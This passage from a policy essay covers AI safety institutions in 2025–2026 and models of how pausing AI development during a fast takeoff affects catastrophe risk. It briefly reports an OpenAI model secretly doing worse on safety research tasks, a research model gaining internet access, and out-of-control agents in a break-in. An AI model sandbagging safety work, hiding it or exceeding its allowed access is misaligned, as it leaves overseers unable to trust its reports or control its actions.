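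Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a wide-ranging AI bill that would authorise that amount and have the centre license and oversee organisations that audit AI models. The draft would override more state AI laws than most Democrats would accept. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre into law, making it harder for a hostile administration to dismantle. The House Science Committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Committee members tried to add more money, but a House rule limited them to $20 million.

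In November, the centre's regular budget was still $10 million, despite ten months of support from the White House science adviser, members of both parties and a leading AI company. Ten months is more than half of an 18-month takeoff.

Britain moved faster. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the institute's extra £120 million in October, along with £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in important computer systems and £60 million for AI-based cyber defence. Another £165 million will go to biosecurity, including a new laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving that laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models. The credits will help the laboratory but could make it dependent on companies the government may want to regulate.

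British legal powers are further behind. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mostly describes measures the government will consider, such as a way to report serious AI incidents and near misses. A cybersecurity bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours has not yet become law.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and proposed an international agreement that would let independent experts check developers' work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027, but admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

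More funding can help the institute give better warnings about dangers, but it does not guarantee that the institute will find a way to remove them. In a letter to Burnham, the institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

### The American cyber-defence agency

Geller (2025) reports in *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* that CISA, which helps protect American government networks and infrastructure, had lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, by early June 2025. The losses had little to do with AI. Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025), in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*, linked the planned cuts to White House anger over the agency's work on misinformation, which the administration saw as suppressing conservative views.

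The agency has since tried to rebuild, and by September 2026 about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Even if all of them start work, they will replace only about a quarter of the people who left. They may also lack their predecessors' experience. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked a government watchdog to investigate how the agency had replaced the lost knowledge (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

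The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from the agency and might lead to 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*). Congress may reject the proposal, but if it does not, the agency could lose more than three times as many people as it was about to hire. Yet the June order gave the agency a new role in testing AI and told officials to prioritise the defence of federal computer systems (The White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

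### Political pressure

Much of the pressure on the safety community is public, unlike the secret psychological campaign that trevor feared. In August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI regulation. Supporters of regulation also raise money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

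Legal pressure can be harder for small groups to withstand. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, in connection with its legal fight with Elon Musk. Some called this intimidation. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was involved in their campaigns. Whatever the motive, a group with a handful of employees may have to spend money and time on lawyers instead of research or campaigning.

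AI companies face pressure from the opposite direction. After the Hugging Face incident, House Democrats demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about out-of-control agents, and Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring companies to disclose such attacks. These demands are a normal part of democracy, unlike the violent attack by someone motivated by writings about AI doom. That attack also gave opponents a way to discredit people who had condemned it.

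Nobody has shown how much any of this spending or legal action has changed AI policy. The clearest political damage to safety institutions came from decisions within the US government, such as removing Burns and making cuts at CISA.

### Safety research done by AI

If human institutions cannot grow fast enough, AI will have to do more of the safety work. This might work well, but OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

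If AI does less safety work than it appears to, the shortfall matters more in a fast takeoff, because AI has to do a larger share of the work. Suppose each new model requires 100 person-months of safety work, and a company's researchers can do 100 person-months a year. If the company builds one model a year, they can do all the work. If it builds four, they can do only a quarter, and AI has to do the other 300 person-months. If the AI does a third less than it appears to, a quarter of the necessary safety work is missing. The researchers could check the AI's work more carefully, but that would take time they need for their own share.

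### Whether speed caused the changes

Britain and the United States have faced the same advances in AI, so the speed of those advances cannot explain why the British institute gained money and the American one lost its independence. Domestic politics explains the difference better. The timing also supports this, because by June 2025 CISA had lost staff and the American institute no longer had "safety" in its name, several months before METR's measurements show Anthropic's progress speeding up.

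The speed of AI progress seems to explain much of Britain's response. Burnham cited the institute's warning that AI capable of improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". He also pointed to a recent attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that he thought AI had assisted. Secrecy is the harm most plausibly connected to AI's progress, since Anthropic's redactions and the American government's classified testing both concern abilities that have recently become much more valuable or dangerous.

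On balance, the events of 2025 and 2026 support the hopeful prediction about attention and formal rules, and in Britain about money, but the gloomy prediction about what the public gets to see. They give less support to the idea that faster AI progress directly destroys safety institutions, because most of the cuts and departures had other causes. Still, a fast takeoff would leave little time to repair damage from any cause. CISA, for example, lost about 1,000 people in less than five months, and 15 months later it was still waiting for clearance to hire 250.

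## What slowing down would buy

Slowing AI development would give safety institutions more time to rebuild and grow, but an extra month would help much more at some points than at others. Well before takeoff, researchers can study only weak systems, and governments see little reason to hurry. During takeoff, researchers can test the systems that worry them. Near the end of takeoff, an extra month may mean another month with a very dangerous model in use and little left to prepare for.

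### The case for an early, gradual takeoff

Sam Altman once wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the best argument its authors could find for this view, although they do not fully accept it themselves. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI.) The argument has four steps:

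1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with sudden jumps. Governments can respond as dangers become clear, and developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon. With only a few leading companies, agreement is easier, and they have less unused computing power to exploit.
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems, regulators can see what they are regulating, and the public can get used to AI.
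4. People can get through such a takeoff safely. Companies could agree to slow down once a test reveals a dangerous ability, and AI assistants could do much of the alignment research, since checking that research should be easier than doing it.

The authors concede that a slow takeoff that starts late would be better still, because it would add time before takeoff without shortening the takeoff itself. The case for hurrying therefore depends heavily on the second step, and especially on unused computing power.

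Suppose the supply of AI chips doubles every six months and governments ban larger training runs for two years. When the ban ends, companies can use 16 times as much computing power as before. They might make an advance in one jump that would otherwise have been spread over four doublings, with six months to study each one. This unused capacity is called a compute overhang. A sudden inflow of money or a breakthrough in chip design could also create one.

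One commenter guessed that software and hardware contribute about equally to progress, so a six-month pause before takeoff would shorten takeoff itself by about three months. Another thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it. If both are right, the pause adds six months before takeoff at the expense of time worth thirty such months. But if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months before it, the pause is worthwhile.

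### Objections to hurrying

Companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff. As another commenter on the post pointed out, the speed depends mostly on the technology, and a company can make takeoff start sooner much more easily than it can make it slower. If takeoff is fast anyway, hurrying only shortens the time before it starts.

Hurrying could make takeoff faster. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes that takeoff begins when AI reaches a fixed level of ability, which companies can reach by spending more on computing or by improving their software. If they spend more, they get there sooner, with more easy software improvements still to make and more computing power to run the automated researchers that make them. In the model, raising spending three times as fast before takeoff roughly doubles takeoff's top speed.

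The model's numbers are only illustrative. One commenter argued that it underestimates the benefits of spending early, because the world's supply of AI chips keeps growing and leaves room for a larger jump later. But if the mechanism is right, speeding up AI development slows takeoff only when the speedup comes from better software instead of bigger budgets, and pausing software research while chips improve would make takeoff faster.

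The second step has also weakened since the post appeared. All the leading companies were Western then, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The fourth step relies on AI assistants doing safety work honestly, and OpenAI has already found a model that secretly did some of it badly.

Starting takeoff later would also give people more years to use AI before an intelligence explosion. Officials could learn to make better decisions with it, and people could use it to settle disagreements and strengthen their defences against disease. Wider use would also give propagandists a cheap source of misinformation, making agreement harder, and might help more people develop biological weapons. It probably prepares society more than it harms it, because most AI-assisted propaganda campaigns have struggled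 to find an audience and institutions need years of practice before they can rely on a new tool. But that could easily change if models become much more useful for making weapons.

### How the value of a month changes

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a mathematical model to calculate what a month is worth at different points in takeoff. In the model, a company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 50 percent of it to make AI more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Takeoff starts with the automated coder and ends with AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. It takes 18 months, but half of the gain in ability comes in the last three because better AI speeds up research.

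The danger in any month is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

where *h* is the state hazard of the current model, *k* is the step hazard of each unit of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At full speed, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75 percent.

Pausing for a month adds knowledge that protects everything still to come, but it also means another month with the current model. The net saving is

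*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the knowledge gained in a month, *A* is all the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of a month spent waiting. The table applies this to a one-month pause, after which the company continues at its original pace.

| When the pause starts | Later hazard removed | Hazard from waiting | Chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | | | 75% |
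| Month 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 72% |
| Month 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 73% |
| Month 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 74% |
| Month 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | 78% |

A pause stops being worthwhile just before month 16, because by then the current model is itself dangerous and much of the hazard that new knowledge could have reduced has passed.

These figures rest on judgments. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. Surveys of AI researchers have given much lower median risks, of 5 to 10 percent. A lower overall risk would shrink both hazard columns in proportion, so a pause would reduce risk by less but would stop being worthwhile at the same date. The 8.3 percent is also an assumption, chosen so that a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk to 40 percent, which is itself an AI Futures Project judgment.

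Nobody knows how productive safety research is, but this uncertainty matters much less for an early pause than for a later one. A month of research has to remove only about 0.2 percent of later hazard to make up for the wait at month 0, compared with about 24 percent at month 17. The case for an early pause therefore holds even if safety research is quite unproductive, at least if the first AI systems in takeoff are as safe as the model assumes.

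The best time to pause also depends on whether early lessons still apply to later models. If they do, and the company pauses for 12 months at the start and uses its capability research computing for safety research instead, the risk falls to 15 percent. But if half of the knowledge becomes obsolete during takeoff, while stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2. The risk is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. This supports the claim that time during takeoff can be worth more than time before it, but the advantage is small and disappears if the company waits too long.

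### When slowing down raises the risk

If safety research achieves nothing, a slow takeoff can be worse than a fast one. Suppose a rule limits capability research to 7.7 percent of the company's computing power instead of 50 percent. Takeoff then lasts 30 months instead of 18, and the state hazard added by the extra months raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent.

A 12-month pause at the start, by contrast, lowers the risk from 75 to about 70 percent, even if nobody learns anything during it. The company waits while its model is still fairly safe, and the company's computing power keeps growing, so it gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster when it resumes. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 13.

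So a compute overhang reduces risk in this example, even though it is the main danger cited in the case for hurrying, because the model assumes that a step is equally dangerous however quickly the company takes it. If rushing makes people miss warning signs, an overhang could do more harm than good. The model also leaves out everything the rest of society might do with the extra time, such as fixing software or passing laws.

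### Rivals and secret development

If one country pauses, others can catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a second country starts six months behind the leader and initially gets 81 percent of its progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because there is less and less left to copy.

If both countries race, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leading country alone, with extra safety research, cuts this to 29 percent, and a joint pause to 27 percent. But if the leader slows down only when its own monthly risk would exceed a fixed limit, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 97 percent. The limit takes effect only late in takeoff, so the leader spends months with very dangerous AI while an unrestrained follower catches up. Without a rival, the same rule would reduce the leader's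 own risk from 75 to 65 percent.

The benefits of pausing depend on whether the first country to complete takeoff can protect everyone from the other's AI. With a 24-month joint pause, the risk in the model is 7 percent if it can and 79 percent if it cannot, because the follower would then still have to go through its own dangerous takeoff. Very few of the model's assumptions matter as much as this one, and there is no evidence yet on whether the first country could provide that protection.

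A joint pause also becomes harder to maintain over time. Chips keep improving, so a country that secretly resumes development can catch up sooner. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. Each side therefore has to detect cheating faster, which takes more monitoring. In the paper's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive for the countries to accept after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

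### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its work several times in 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause model training. He added that AI developers may have to slow down so that society can "harden" against new abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

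In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down to let risk prevention keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to an incident. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing AI to safety projects.

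*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

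The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff and AI agents can keep looking for better methods and improving existing models through other kinds of training. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever they have discovered since November, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period, during which it will not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long such waits would delay superintelligence (ASI). The table compares its results with Lifland's.

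| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated about 2 weeks later; nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for every new model (60–90 days in Lifland's estimate) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

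A 14-day wait has more effect than a six-week delay in pretraining because it slows the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, and does so with every new model. Even so, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates are not independent, because both use the AI Futures Project's takeoff model.

Limits on pretraining alone have a similar weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain level of "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text, until people can better understand and monitor AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but consider other limits more effective. A company could stay within the limit and still make large gains in later training, or it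 could manipulate the score.

Amodei had hoped slowing down might provide an extra year or two, but none of these measures comes close. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would require an international agreement because the American lead is much shorter.

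These estimates measure how much later dangerous AI will arrive but leave out how much better prepared people will be. If 100 more people working on safety find a way to prevent a serious failure, the benefit could be far greater than that of a few days' delay. Anthropic has not yet published results that would show whether this is happening.

### Making the time count

Pausing the training of new models gives defenders more time to prepare for those models only. It does not stop existing ones from spreading. Attackers will get today's best hacking abilities when open models catch up, whether or not Anthropic trains its next model in January. People will also keep talking to the chatbots they already use, so any harm from those conversations will continue.

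At this autumn's rate of about a hundred fixes a month, maintainers would fix about 150 of the 4,458 open flaws in Anthropic's count during a six-week pause. To fix more, they would need more money and staff. Six weeks is enough for an urgent round of updates, but replacing old equipment in hospitals and utilities would require a slowdown lasting years.

Before takeoff ends, regulators could use the extra time to put in place auditors, triggers for a longer pause, and the legal power to enforce one. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) recommends that outside groups measure AI progress, how much AI research is automated, and how companies divide their computing power. Without these measurements, a government could not tell whether a company had slowed down.

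They also need evidence about how well safety research works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a regulator that wants to cap monthly risk without delaying any advance by more than a year. By the end of takeoff, the company must make its AI about 57 times safer than it would be with no safety research. If that research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no schedule can satisfy both conditions. A regulator that promised both without knowing this might have to break one promise halfway through takeoff.

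Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns are a good first step, but that companies need to use them to put serious preventive controls in place. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one way to reserve the time for safety work. A developer would file a short digital fingerprint of a new model's weights with an auditor. For a fixed period afterwards, perhaps 10 days at first and eventually 90, the developer's staff could use the model only for safety testing. A longer wait would help reveal problems that appear only when many agents work together or a task lasts for weeks.

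Security teams could make the slowdown last longer by isolating the weights, restricting access to training methods and making distillation harder before the next model is ready to steal. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lets the leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12 without being overtaken. If the leader uses all of that time for safety research, the global risk falls from 29 to 18 percent.
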